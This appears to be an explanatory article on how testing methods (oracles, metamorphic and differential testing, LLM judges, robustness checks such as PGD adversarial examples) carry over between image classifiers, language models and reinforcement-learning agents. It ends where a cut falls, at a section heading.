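# Testing machine learning systems: which methods carry over between image classifiers, language models and reinforcement-learning agents

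## What a test needs, and how the three kinds of system differ

Machine learning testing means running a trained model, or a product built around one, to find where its behaviour differs from what people require. The field grew out of software testing and takes most of its methods from it. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), an early survey, defines testing as any activity designed to reveal a bug, and a bug as any imperfection that makes the existing behaviour differ from the required behaviour. Researchers developed many of the methods on image classifiers and later tried them on language models and reinforcement-learning agents. These systems differ enough that a method can run without trouble on a new kind of system and still produce a number that means little.

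A traffic-sign classifier is a typical image classifier. It receives a camera image as a grid of pixel values and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Its developers train it on images that people have labelled.

A language model that answers customers of an online shop takes in text and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the shop also lets it look up orders and issue refunds, it becomes a language-model agent, which is a language model that acts over many steps by using tools, files or websites.

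In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action, and gets back a numerical reward and the next observation (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, *Gimitest*, 2026). Training pushes the agent towards actions that earn more reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks its next action. A driving policy, for example, controls a car. *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on finding failures in such agents, writes the action at step t as a_t = π(o_t), where o_t is the observation and π the policy. An episode ends when the agent completes the task, fails or runs out of time, and the sequence of states and actions in an episode is called a trajectory. A state can include facts missing from the observation, such as how slippery the road is.

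### A test in conventional software

Suppose a programmer writes a function that adds 20 per cent sales tax to a price. A tester runs it on an input of 100 and compares the result with 120, the correct output under the tax rule. If the function returns 102, the test fails, and the programmer can trace the failure to a line of code and change it.

The system under test is whatever the tester is checking, here the tax function. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the system's output counts as correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. They formally define an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of stimuli and observations to true or false, where "partial" means that the oracle returns no verdict for some behaviour. They also allow for probabilistic oracles, which return a number between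 0 and 1.

Their survey compares an oracle with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no practical oracle is both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* makes the same point less formally, describing oracles as heuristics that are useful for making decisions but sometimes misleading.

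### Why learned systems break the pattern

The sign classifier has no equivalent of the tax rule, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixel values make a stop sign. The labelled training images serve as a substitute for a specification, and training turns them into numerical weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for bugs in the data and the software framework as well as in the program that does the learning.

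Knowing the right output is also harder, for different reasons in each system. A person can look at a photograph of a sign and name it, so an oracle exists, but every label costs money. Labelling reaches its limits sooner with a language model. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) argues that real confidence in such a model often requires tests on millions of inputs, and that human labellers may not even agree on what a correct answer looks like. For the driving policy, a simulator can detect collisions automatically, but not whether steering two degrees to the left at a given moment was right, since several manoeuvres might have led safely through the same junction.

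Convenient oracles can fail on either of Barr's two properties. An oracle that accepts only the exact wording of a reference answer is sound if the reference is right, but badly incomplete because it rejects every good paraphrase. A collision detector used alone is unsound because it accepts a car that runs a red light at an empty junction.

A failure in a learned system also can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Terragni notes that the cause may lie among billions of parameters, trained on data the tester never saw. Developers can try to correct the behaviour by filtering the outputs, rewording the instructions or training the model further, but they won't have located a fault as the tax programmer did.

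Conventional testing still has a large role because most products contain a lot of ordinary code. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, divide a language-model application into an outer shell (interfaces, parsing, retries), a layer that assembles the prompt, and the model itself. They find that ordinary unit tests apply directly to the shell. The prompt layer needs tests that compare meanings, and the model needs statistical evaluation. Faults also cross between layers. For example, a formatting error in the shell can produce a bad prompt and then a wrong answer about a refund, even when the model works correctly.

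Testers therefore have to say exactly which system they tested. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) defines the system under test as a particular component with a particular model and settings, so changing any of these creates a new system that may behave differently on the same input. In reinforcement learning, a failure recorded during training comes from an earlier policy than the one the developers ship, so *DreamTest* re-runs each recorded configuration with the final agent before counting the failure.

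### Testing, verification and access

Many methods depend on the idea of a perturbation, a small change to an input that should not change the right answer, such as a slight brightening of a photograph. For images, testers can measure how small the change is. Write h for the classifier, x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. In the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, the classifier is robust at x, up to a limit δ, if

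h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ δ.

The subscript p determines how distance is measured. When p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value; when p = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance; and when p = 0, it is the number of pixel values that changed.

Testing checks only some of the altered images. It can refute the property by finding one that receives a different label, but it can't prove the property, because there are far too many images to check them all. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are about 10^1,466 possible images.

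Verification means proving that the property holds for the whole set. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish a yes-or-no guarantee, which comes with a counterexample when the answer is no, from approximate and statistical guarantees. Even for simple constraints on inputs and outputs, verification is typically NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The verifiers in their survey either handled only small networks or gave only approximate bounds.

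Tests also differ in how much access to the system they need. A tester with access to the internals can read the weights, watch individual neurons and calculate how each input value affects the output. Other testers see only the output, which may be the label, the reply or the movement of the car. Verification usually needs access to the internals, and so do some testing methods, such as neuron coverage, which counts how many of a network's neurons a set of tests activates.

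### How the field grew

Early research on testing machine learning systems concentrated on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, as the sign classifier does. An early survey by Huang and colleagues reviewed 202 papers on deep neural networks, most of them published after 2017, covering attacks, defences and explanation methods as well as testing and verification. Another, by Zhang and colleagues, focused more narrowly on testing and collected 144 papers, 85 per cent of them from 2016 or later. About 120 of these dealt with supervised learning, and only one tested reinforcement learning.

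By 2023 researchers had a standard set of methods for testing machine learning systems. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) lists several that were carried over from conventional software, including metamorphic testing (checking how outputs respond to known changes in the input), differential testing (comparing several systems on the same input) and fuzzing (running a system on many generated inputs). It also reports that most of this research examined the model on its own, and much less of it examined finished products.

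Work on testing reinforcement learning came later. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026), which is presented as the first review of its subject, found 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025. Of these, 57 per cent date from 2023 and 2024. The two surveys used different search rules, so comparing one paper with 49 gives only a rough measure of growth. Sunba and colleagues still list underdeveloped oracles and reliance on simple tasks among the main difficulties.

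Standards bodies have also extended their software-testing standards to AI. ISO and IEC, which jointly publish international computing standards, issued guidelines on testing AI-based systems as part of their software-testing series (ISO/IEC, 2020). *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (ISO/IEC, 2025) explains how to apply that series to AI systems and their components.

### Five differences that decide whether a method can move

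| | Traffic-sign classifier | Language model answering customers | Driving policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Continuous pixel values | Discrete tokens | Mostly continuous sensor readings, plus a starting scene |
| Right answers | One label | Many acceptable replies | Many acceptable manoeuvres |
| What the oracle judges | A single output | A reply, or a trajectory if the model uses tools | A trajectory |
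| Repeatability | Nearly exact | Varies between runs, often even at the least random setting | Good in a simulator with fixed random numbers, poor on a road |
| Size and access | Small enough to inspect; developers hold the weights | Billions of parameters; often outputs only | Often small in research; each run costs simulator time |

**Inputs.** Surveys of neural networks usually treat an image as a list of real numbers between 0 and 1, so a tester can make changes as small as desired and follow the slope of the model's output towards an error. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because no token lies halfway between "refund" and "replacement", and inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Dobslaw and colleagues therefore separate variations that change wording or format but preserve meaning from variations that shift the meaning, and somebody has to check which kind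 a given edit is. For a driving policy, the tester can vary the starting position, the weather and the grip of the tyres as well as the sensor readings.

**Right answers.** *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes language models as "oracle-deficient systems". Part of the reason is that different outputs can be equally good. In the experiments of *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 distinct versions of a program per experiment. All of them were correct, but they differed in variable names, comments and layout. A tester who counted any difference as a fault would have reported faults in correct programs.

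A tester chooses every input to an image classifier, whereas in testing a reinforcement-learning policy, the tester chooses the starting conditions and the policy's own actions then help determine what it observes next. If the policy is driving a car, for example, a small steering error changes the next camera image, and the error may grow or the policy may correct it. A wrong action is therefore not necessarily a failure, and a crash may not be traceable to a single wrong action, so the oracle has to evaluate the whole run. In Gross and colleagues' example of a landing spacecraft, the oracle checks whether the craft lands without crashing or running out of fuel.

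**Repeatability.** Language models normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. Replies often vary even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it adds, a different order gives slightly different totals, which occasionally changes which token is most probable. The rest of the reply then builds on that token. The same rounding occurs in image classifiers, but it can change the predicted label only when two labels nearly tie.

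The effect is large enough to make a comparison of single runs unreliable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature 0, and 1,000 identical ones after fixing the order of the additions. Only people who run the model themselves can fix the order, and doing so slows the model down, by about 34 per cent on average in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, notes that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0 at all. If the shop's assistant talks to customers at a higher temperature, a test at 0 does not test the system they use.

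Dobslaw and colleagues propose accepting the variation and judging repeated runs together, which they call an aggregated oracle. None of the three popular open-source tools they examined could combine repeated runs of one input this way. The rule for combining verdicts depends on the requirement. A test that the reply follows a given data format should fail if a single run breaks the format, whereas a test that the reply is polite might pass if most runs comply. The number of runs also matters. A model that gives a wrong refund period in 5 per cent of independent runs will pass a single run 95 per cent of the time and 20 runs in a row about 36 per cent of the time.

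Most of the randomness in testing the driving policy comes from outside the policy, in traffic, weather and sensor noise. A simulator can reproduce a crash exactly by replaying the same random numbers, which is impossible on a real road. Sunba and colleagues name inconsistent fault detection as one result of this randomness.

**Size and access.** A method that must examine every neuron may be feasible for a sign classifier but impractical for a model with billions of parameters, even when its developer has published the weights. When the weights are private, an outside tester cannot use such a method at all. Ma and colleagues note that testers typically treat the language model in an application as a black box, which rules out much of the toolkit built for classifiers. For a driving policy, simulation time is often the scarcer resource, because each test is a whole episode.

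### Three questions about transfer

Transfer means using a test method developed for one kind of system on another. Whether it works depends on three questions: whether a tester can run the method on the new system, whether it finds real failures there, and whether its score or guarantee still means the same thing. A yes to one does not settle the others.

One simple robustness check is to add faint noise to a few thousand images of signs and count how many labels change. Faint noise doesn't change which sign an image shows, so if the classifier labelled the clean image correctly, any changed label is an error. The share of labels that change is therefore a fair measure of how fragile the classifier is to noise of that strength.

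The tester can run the same check on the driving policy almost unchanged, since the policy also receives camera images. But the policy outputs a steering angle, which will shift by a fraction of a degree on almost every frame, so the share of changed outputs is almost uninformative. The tester can instead count the noisy runs that end off the road. This is a sensible measure, but of something different, because it depends on the policy's ability to recover as well as its perception, and on how closely the simulator resembles a real road (the mismatch between them is called the reality gap).

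The check cannot run unchanged on the language model, because there is no faint noise to add to a word. A tester can instead introduce spelling mistakes or paraphrases and look for changed replies. Some changes will be real failures, such as a refund period that moves from 30 days to 14, but others will only reword the same answer, so a person or a program has to sort them. Guarantees are harder to carry over than searches for failures. A guarantee that no change to any pixel value below a set limit alters the label covers images that look alike to a person. A guarantee that no change of two words alters the answer would cover harmless synonyms, but also complete reversals of the question, which ought to change the answer.

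## Checking outputs when the right answer is unknown

Adding noise to a photograph and paraphrasing a question are both forms of metamorphic testing. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks how this affects the output, so they don't need to know the correct output for either input. Terragni traces the method to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu.

### How a metamorphic test works

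Suppose a program computes sines and the tester has no table of sines to check it against. The tester does know that sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, and can use this in four steps:

1. Choose a source input, such as x = 0.5, and run the program. It returns 0.4794.
2. Transform the source input by subtracting it from π.
3. Run the program on the result, 2.6416, which is the follow-up input.
4. Compare the two outputs. They should match, apart from rounding.

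If the program returns 0.4801 for the follow-up input, at least one output is wrong, although the tester can't tell which.

The identity is an example of a metamorphic relation, a rule saying how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as

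R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)),

where f is the system under test, R_i is a relation between inputs and R_o is a relation between outputs. For the sine program, R_i is x₂ = π − x₁ and R_o is f(x₂) = f(x₁).

A correct program must satisfy the relation, but an incorrect one may satisfy it too. A program that computed x(π − x) by mistake would return 1.3208 for both inputs above and pass every test based on this relation. Adding the relation sin(−x) = −sin x would reveal the error, which is why testers normally use several relations. Each takes some thought to write, but Terragni points out that this is a one-time effort, and the relation can then check any number of inputs without labels.

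The same four steps apply to learned systems:

| | Traffic-sign classifier | Language model answering customers | Driving policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source input | A photograph of a stop sign | "How long do I have to return a jacket?" | A motorway scene with six other cars |
| Transformation | Brighten every pixel by 10 per cent | Paraphrase the question | Remove one car ahead |
| Follow-up input | The brighter photograph | "What is the time limit for sending back a jacket?" | The same scene with five other cars |
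| Comparison | The label should stay the same | The number of days should stay the same | If the policy avoided a crash among six cars, it should avoid one among five |

According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language-model agents, early tests of autonomous driving systems used brightness changes, rotation and blur as relations. The relation has to suit the task. A rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but rotating a "turn left" sign by 90 degrees can turn it into a "straight ahead" sign. Sometimes the output should change in a predictable way. For example, a classifier should label the mirror image of a "turn left" sign as "turn right".

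For agents that use tools, *ReliabilityBench* compares the final state of the system instead of the text. If two customers ask for the same refund in different words, the shop's records should show the same refund afterwards, even if the assistant worded its replies differently or used its tools in a different order. This avoids much of the difficulty of comparing replies, but it works only for tasks that leave a checkable result.

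### Comparing several systems

Metamorphic testing runs one system on several inputs, whereas differential testing runs several systems on one input. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026), a study of how file formats affect document tools built on language models, draws this distinction. If two sign classifiers label a photograph "stop" and a third labels it "speed limit 50", at least one is wrong. A person then has to examine only the photographs on which the classifiers disagree. DeepXplore, an early tool for testing neural networks, used disagreement in this way.

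Comparing systems' outputs doesn't reveal mistakes the systems share. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 5 of the same 100 photographs, and they give the same wrong label on 4 of them. Comparing their labels flags only the 2 photographs that one classifier got wrong and the other got right, and misses the 4 on which they agree. Shared mistakes are likely when both classifiers learned from the same photographs or the same mistaken labels, and adding a third classifier trained on the same data would do little to reveal them.

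Disagreement is also a weaker sign of a fault in language models and driving policies, because several different outputs can be right. A second policy is often more useful for checking whether a scenario that the first policy failed can be completed at all.

Metamorphic testing can miss an error that a single system makes consistently. If a language model wrongly gives the refund period as 14 days for every paraphrase of a question, the test will pass each time. Combining metamorphic and differential testing, as *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) does for autonomous systems, still misses errors that every version makes consistently.

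### A large study of language models

Cho and colleagues measured how often metamorphic tests catch errors in language models and how often they raise false alarms. They first searched for papers on metamorphic testing of language systems up to June 2024. Of the 1,024 papers they reviewed, 44 stated their relations explicitly. From these they compiled 191 distinct relations covering 24 tasks, such as translation and summarising. Most relations require the output to stay equivalent after a harmless change to the input.

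They then implemented 36 relations in a tool called LLMorph and used it to test GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating the sentiment of a text, and naming the relation between two entities. Simple code made changes such as adding typing errors, while Hermes 2 itself produced the paraphrases and other complex changes. To compare free-form answers, the tool used a small neural network that scores how similar two texts are, and treated answers scoring above 0.8 as equivalent.

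In about 560,000 tests, the average failure rate was 18 per cent. It was 14 per cent for GPT-4, 18 per cent for Llama 3 and 21 per cent for Hermes 2. Failure rates varied far more between relations, from 0 to 80 per cent, than between models. The highest rate came from swapping two entities in a one-way relationship, such as a parent and a child, which should reverse the answer.

The datasets already had labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the model's answer to each source input was correct:

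| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

The source answer was marked wrong in about 37 per cent of tests, made up of 10 per cent where the relation detected a problem and 27 per cent where it did not. Some of the answers in the 27 per cent were probably correct. In the task on relations between entities, the dataset often lists several valid answers and the researchers kept one at random, so a model could give a correct answer that didn't match the label. Even so, the figures suggest that models often repeat a wrong answer after a harmless change. In another 11 per cent of tests, the source answer matched its label but the relation detected a problem. Labels on the source inputs could not have caught these cases, because any error appeared only in the follow-up.

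Three researchers then examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62 per cent to be real failures. *LLMORPH* (2026), a shorter paper about the tool, reports that false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 70 per cent depending on the relation and task. The researchers drew three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so rarely violated relations counted as much as frequently violated ones. The 62 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of all violations that were real failures, and multiplying it by the 18 per cent failure rate would not give the models' true error rate.

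Finally, Cho and colleagues measured flakiness, meaning how often a test gives different results when repeated. They took the 99,099 tests that had failed and ran each nine more times. 28 per cent failed in all ten runs, 62 per cent failed in at least six, and 8 per cent failed only the first time. They conclude that flakiness is not a major concern. This seems somewhat generous, since 38 per cent failed in five runs or fewer. They also didn't repeat the tests that had passed, some of which might have failed on another run.

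Repeating a test does not reliably separate real failures from false alarms either. Among the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input, 46 per cent failed all ten times, compared with 21 per cent of the real failures. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning of a question will keep producing a different answer, because the correct answer has changed too.

### Why text gives more false alarms than images

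Brightening a photograph is a simple calculation, and the tester controls exactly how much each pixel changes. A modest increase rarely alters what the photograph shows, and comparing two labels is trivial. With text, both the transformation and the comparison can go wrong.

Changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms in the study by Cho and colleagues. Under one relation, adding a misspelling should not change the answer, but the tool turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, which a person might not understand either. A change that is valid for one task can also be invalid for another. Replacing "great" with "superb" leaves most questions about a film unchanged, but it may reasonably raise a sentiment score.

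*Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) gives garbled inputs less weight by multiplying a relation's failure rate by a score for how similar the original and altered texts are. In the paper's example, mild typing errors with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 score 0.29. Severe errors with a failure rate of 0.68 but a similarity of 0.11 score only 0.07. This works well enough for gibberish, but similarity scores are less reliable for small edits that reverse the meaning, such as inserting "not".

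Comparing outputs also causes errors. In question answering, 31 per cent of the false alarms arose because the similarity score treated "unknown" and a longer reply with the same meaning as different answers. In the task on relations between entities, 24 per cent arose because two different answers were both right, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relation to Charles I. The task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another avoided these errors because the model had to choose one of three fixed labels. The false alarms therefore come partly from free-form output, and when a language model returns a label, its outputs are as easy to compare as an image classifier's.

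Randomness also causes problems for any relation that requires equal outputs. Suppose the shop's assistant answers "30 days" in 90 per cent of runs and "14 days" in the other 10 per cent, however the customer words the question. A single run of each of two wordings will give different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. The assistant's fault is inconsistency, not sensitivity to wording. A tester can measure this background rate by running the same wording twice, and the catalogue compiled by Cho and colleagues includes a relation in which the input doesn't change. If paraphrases produce disagreement much more often than repeats do, wording matters. A more thorough tester can run each wording many times and compare how often each answer appears, though this takes more computation.

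*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that people usually guess relations, mine them from data or crowd-source them, so the relations may be wrong. Mathematical optimisation is a rare exception because its theory supplies provable relations.

### Newer models and logical rewording

The models Cho and colleagues tested are now old. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, several generations ago. More recent work has turned to logic, where it is easier to be sure that two questions mean the same thing. *LGMT* (2026), for instance, derives its relations from logical equivalences.

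Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 base questions and four rewordings of each, and tested several models on them in April 2026. One kind of rewording uses the contrapositive, so "if it is raining, the ground is wet" becomes "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Others add a double negative, use the passive voice, or reverse the question so that the answer should flip. A model counts as consistent on a question only if it answers all five versions correctly. The benchmark therefore needs known answers, and a model that was wrong in the same way on all five versions would fail it but pass a true metamorphic test.

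| Model | Base questions correct | All five versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Some drop is unavoidable, because a model has more chances to make an error on five questions than on one. If GPT-5.4-mini made errors independently at the same rate as on the base questions, it would get all five right about 94.6 per cent of the time. Its actual score was far lower, at 60.3 per cent, so the rewording clearly affects its accuracy. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 93.2 per cent, which is below its actual score, so there is no sign that rewording made it less accurate overall.

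GPT-5.4-mini failed mostly on logical changes. It answered both the base question and the contrapositive correctly in 72.4 per cent of cases, compared with 98.7 per cent for the passive voice. More reasoning helped with negation, but it led GPT-5.4 to answer "cannot be determined" 119 times on questions about "all" and "some", and that answer was wrong every time. Gu and Chen did not test how people handle the same questions, and few customers would ask a question containing a double negative. The results show that newer models can still be inconsistent, but they don't update the 18 per cent failure rate for ordinary text.

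### Easier situations for reinforcement-learning policies

A driving policy that crashes is not necessarily faulty, because the crash may have been unavoidable. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) uses easier situations to find failures that a better policy could have avoided.

Let P(π, s) be the probability that a policy π fails when it starts from state s, and let P\*(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from there. (Here π stands for the policy, not the number.) Eniser and colleagues define a bug as a state where P(π, s) > P\*(s). Nobody usually knows P\*, but a tester can often tell that a state t is at least as easy as s, so that P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s). If the policy nevertheless fails more often from t than from s, then

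P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t),

and t must be a bug. The tester can estimate the first inequality by running the policy. The next follows from the definition of P\*, and the last from t being easier.

Eniser and colleagues tried this on policies for three simulated tasks. They made a motorway scene easier by removing a car, a moon landing easier by lowering the ground, and a walking robot's route easier by smoothing it. The changes had to be small. A policy that does well in one state will rarely fail in a much easier one, so a large change would reveal little.

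In the motorway task, they could also calculate which failures were avoidable. Their method found 553 bugs on average, against 589 for a perfect oracle, or about 94 per cent. Counting every crash as a bug worked much less well. In the moon-landing task, at least half of the crashes flagged this way could not have been prevented by any policy.

Fixing the simulator's random numbers makes the method faster, because one run from each state is then enough. But a decision may then look wrong only because of bad luck in that run. This was rare in the moon-landing task, where 98 per cent of the bugs found this way remained bugs when the random numbers varied.

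The proof depends on the easier state really being easier. That assumption is safe in the motorway simulation, where other cars hold their lane and speed, so the same driving decisions still work after one car disappears. On a real road, the driver behind the missing car might accelerate into the gap. The method also cannot detect faults in a policy that fails equally often everywhere, since it needs a harder state where the policy does better.

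Later work has extended the idea. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) generated the easier states automatically for planning problems and found bugs much faster than existing oracles that search for a better solution. Gross and colleagues built Gimitest, an open-source tool that lets testers run their own metamorphic tests on policies in widely used simulators. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) looks for inefficient plans instead of crashes. If an agent plans 20 steps to reach a target, forcing it to make an irrelevant movement should not shorten the overall plan. If it does, the original plan was not the best available.

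Other relations specify how the action should change, such as slowing down by 25 per cent in rain or using more thrust when gravity increases. These require more knowledge of the task and are easier to get wrong, because a policy can often respond safely in several ways. Researchers have also begun to write relations for robots that follow natural-language instructions, as in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026).

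### Language models as judges

Metamorphic relations cannot determine whether a reply to a customer is helpful or polite, so many testers now use another language model as a judge. They give it the customer's question, the assistant's reply and a list of criteria, and prompt it for a score or a pass-or-fail verdict. Alternatively, they give it two replies and prompt it to pick the better one. A judge can also compare the outputs in a metamorphic test, where it should treat "unknown" and "the passage does not say" as equivalent. Judging is easiest when the prompt includes the facts, such as the shop's refund policy, because the model can check the reply against them instead of relying on its training.

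A judge is an imperfect oracle, so testers need to compare its verdicts with people's. The agreement rate alone can mislead. If 95 per cent of replies are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything will agree with people 95 per cent of the time but catch no bad replies. It is more informative to report what share of the bad replies the judge rejects and what share of its rejections are correct.

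In *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues compared Gemini models' labels with human labels on two tasks. They first asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether code files contained machine learning tests, letting it criticise and revise its own answers. Its labels matched the human labels for 81.7 per cent of a sample of 126 files. It found 81.0 per cent of the files that contained such tests, and 69.4 per cent of the files it flagged did contain them. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to name the main testing method in each file, its answer matched their own in only 17 of 35 cases.

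Cannavale and colleagues considered the 18 mismatches plausible alternative readings, because one file can use several methods. They may well be right, but they had seen the model's explanations, which could have influenced them, and they don't report how often two people would choose the same method. Low agreement can come from a vague question as well as a poor judge. Grading a free-form reply is usually vaguer than choosing from a list of labels, so these figures may not be typical of judges in general.

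Judges are also known to favour replies that appear in a particular position in the prompt, are longer, or were written by the same model as the judge. Testers can check for the first two biases with metamorphic relations. Swapping the order of two replies should not change which one wins, and padding a reply with repetition should not raise its score. A judge from a different developer is less likely to share the errors of the system under test, although models trained on similar text may still share some.

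*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tests judges in this way on code. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B had to decide whether a refactoring, which should reorganise a program without changing what it does, was correct. The researchers then made irrelevant edits to the programs, such as adding comments or variables, and both models performed about as well as before. Most of GPT-5.4's errors followed the addition of local variables, and none were linked to added comments. However, several hard cases remained hard after the edits, so stable judgements were not always accurate. The researchers also caution that stability does not rule out the models having seen the benchmark during training.

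### How often practitioners use metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing is prominent in research but uncommon in published code. Cannavale and colleagues found 2,018 test files in 398 active open-source machine learning projects. Metamorphic testing was the main method in 67 of the files (3.3 per cent), while 46.2 per cent mainly checked that the software ran without crashing. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model assigned the labels and gave each file only one, but moderate labelling errors would not close the gap.

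In their survey of 100 practitioners, by contrast, 94 had heard of metamorphic testing and 75 said they used it at least about once a month. The researchers recruited people who already knew something about testing machine learning, and people may overstate how often they use a method they recognise. Companies may also run tests that never appear in open-source projects. Still, lack of awareness does not seem to be the main obstacle to wider use.

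The most common reason people gave in the survey for avoiding specialised testing tools in general was that they preferred to write their own checks with tools they already used (40 per cent). Thirty-six per cent said the tools fitted poorly with their existing systems, and 30 per cent mentioned the effort or cost of integrating them. Difficulty in defining metamorphic relations was a more moderate concern than the cost of thorough testing, which 78 per cent named as a challenge, or the lack of clear oracles, which 77 per cent named.

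Some developers write metamorphic tests without a dedicated tool. In GluonNLP, a language-processing library, a test swaps the rows and columns of the input data and checks that the model's output is the same once they are swapped back. This tests the code around the model more than what the model has learned. The industrial examples that Terragni cites, at Meta, NASA and Google, concern other kinds of software, including compilers. For teams that use language models, Terragni recommends starting with five to ten metamorphic relations and rerunning them whenever the model or prompt changes. A sudden rise in the failure rate can reveal a problem even if some individual failures are false alarms.

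## Robustness checks: small changes, natural changes and opponents

A metamorphic test applies a change the tester chose in advance, such as brightening every pixel by 10 per cent. A classifier can pass thousands of these tests and still fail on a different change that is just as small. Robustness checks for image classifiers therefore often search for the most damaging change within a limit. If the search succeeds, it finds an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong.

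### Finding the worst small change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this search as a maximisation problem. Let x be an image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. A common choice is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The tester wants the change δ that achieves

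max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit on the size of the change. Many benchmarks use p = ∞, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. With ε = 8/255, each value can move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network in reasonable time, but projected gradient descent (PGD) usually finds a good approximation. Take a pixel value of 120 and a limit of 8, so that the value must stay between 112 and 128:

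1. Start from a random point within the limit. The pixel might start at 123.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. With a step of 2, the pixel might go from 123 to 125.
4. Return any value that has left its range to the nearest edge. If the pixel reaches 129, set it back to 128. This is the projection.
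5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the label has changed.

In symbols, with α as the step size and Π as the projection, each round computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

The method uses only the sign of the gradient because p = ∞ limits the change to each pixel value separately. For a small change, the loss rises by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. This sum is largest when every δᵢ has the largest allowed size and the same sign as gᵢ. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

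PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, even if another image within the limit has a higher loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that other attacks based on gradients would rarely do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated images with much higher losses.

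They also trained networks on adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their defended network labelled 87.3 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1 per cent under the one-step attack, 50.0 per cent under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under 20 steps. When they made the adversarial images on a copy of the network without the defence, the defended network's accuracy was 86.0 per cent. The same network can therefore look almost immune or quite fragile, depending on how hard the tester searches for adversarial images and which network the tester uses to make them.

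### Why defences need attacks designed against them

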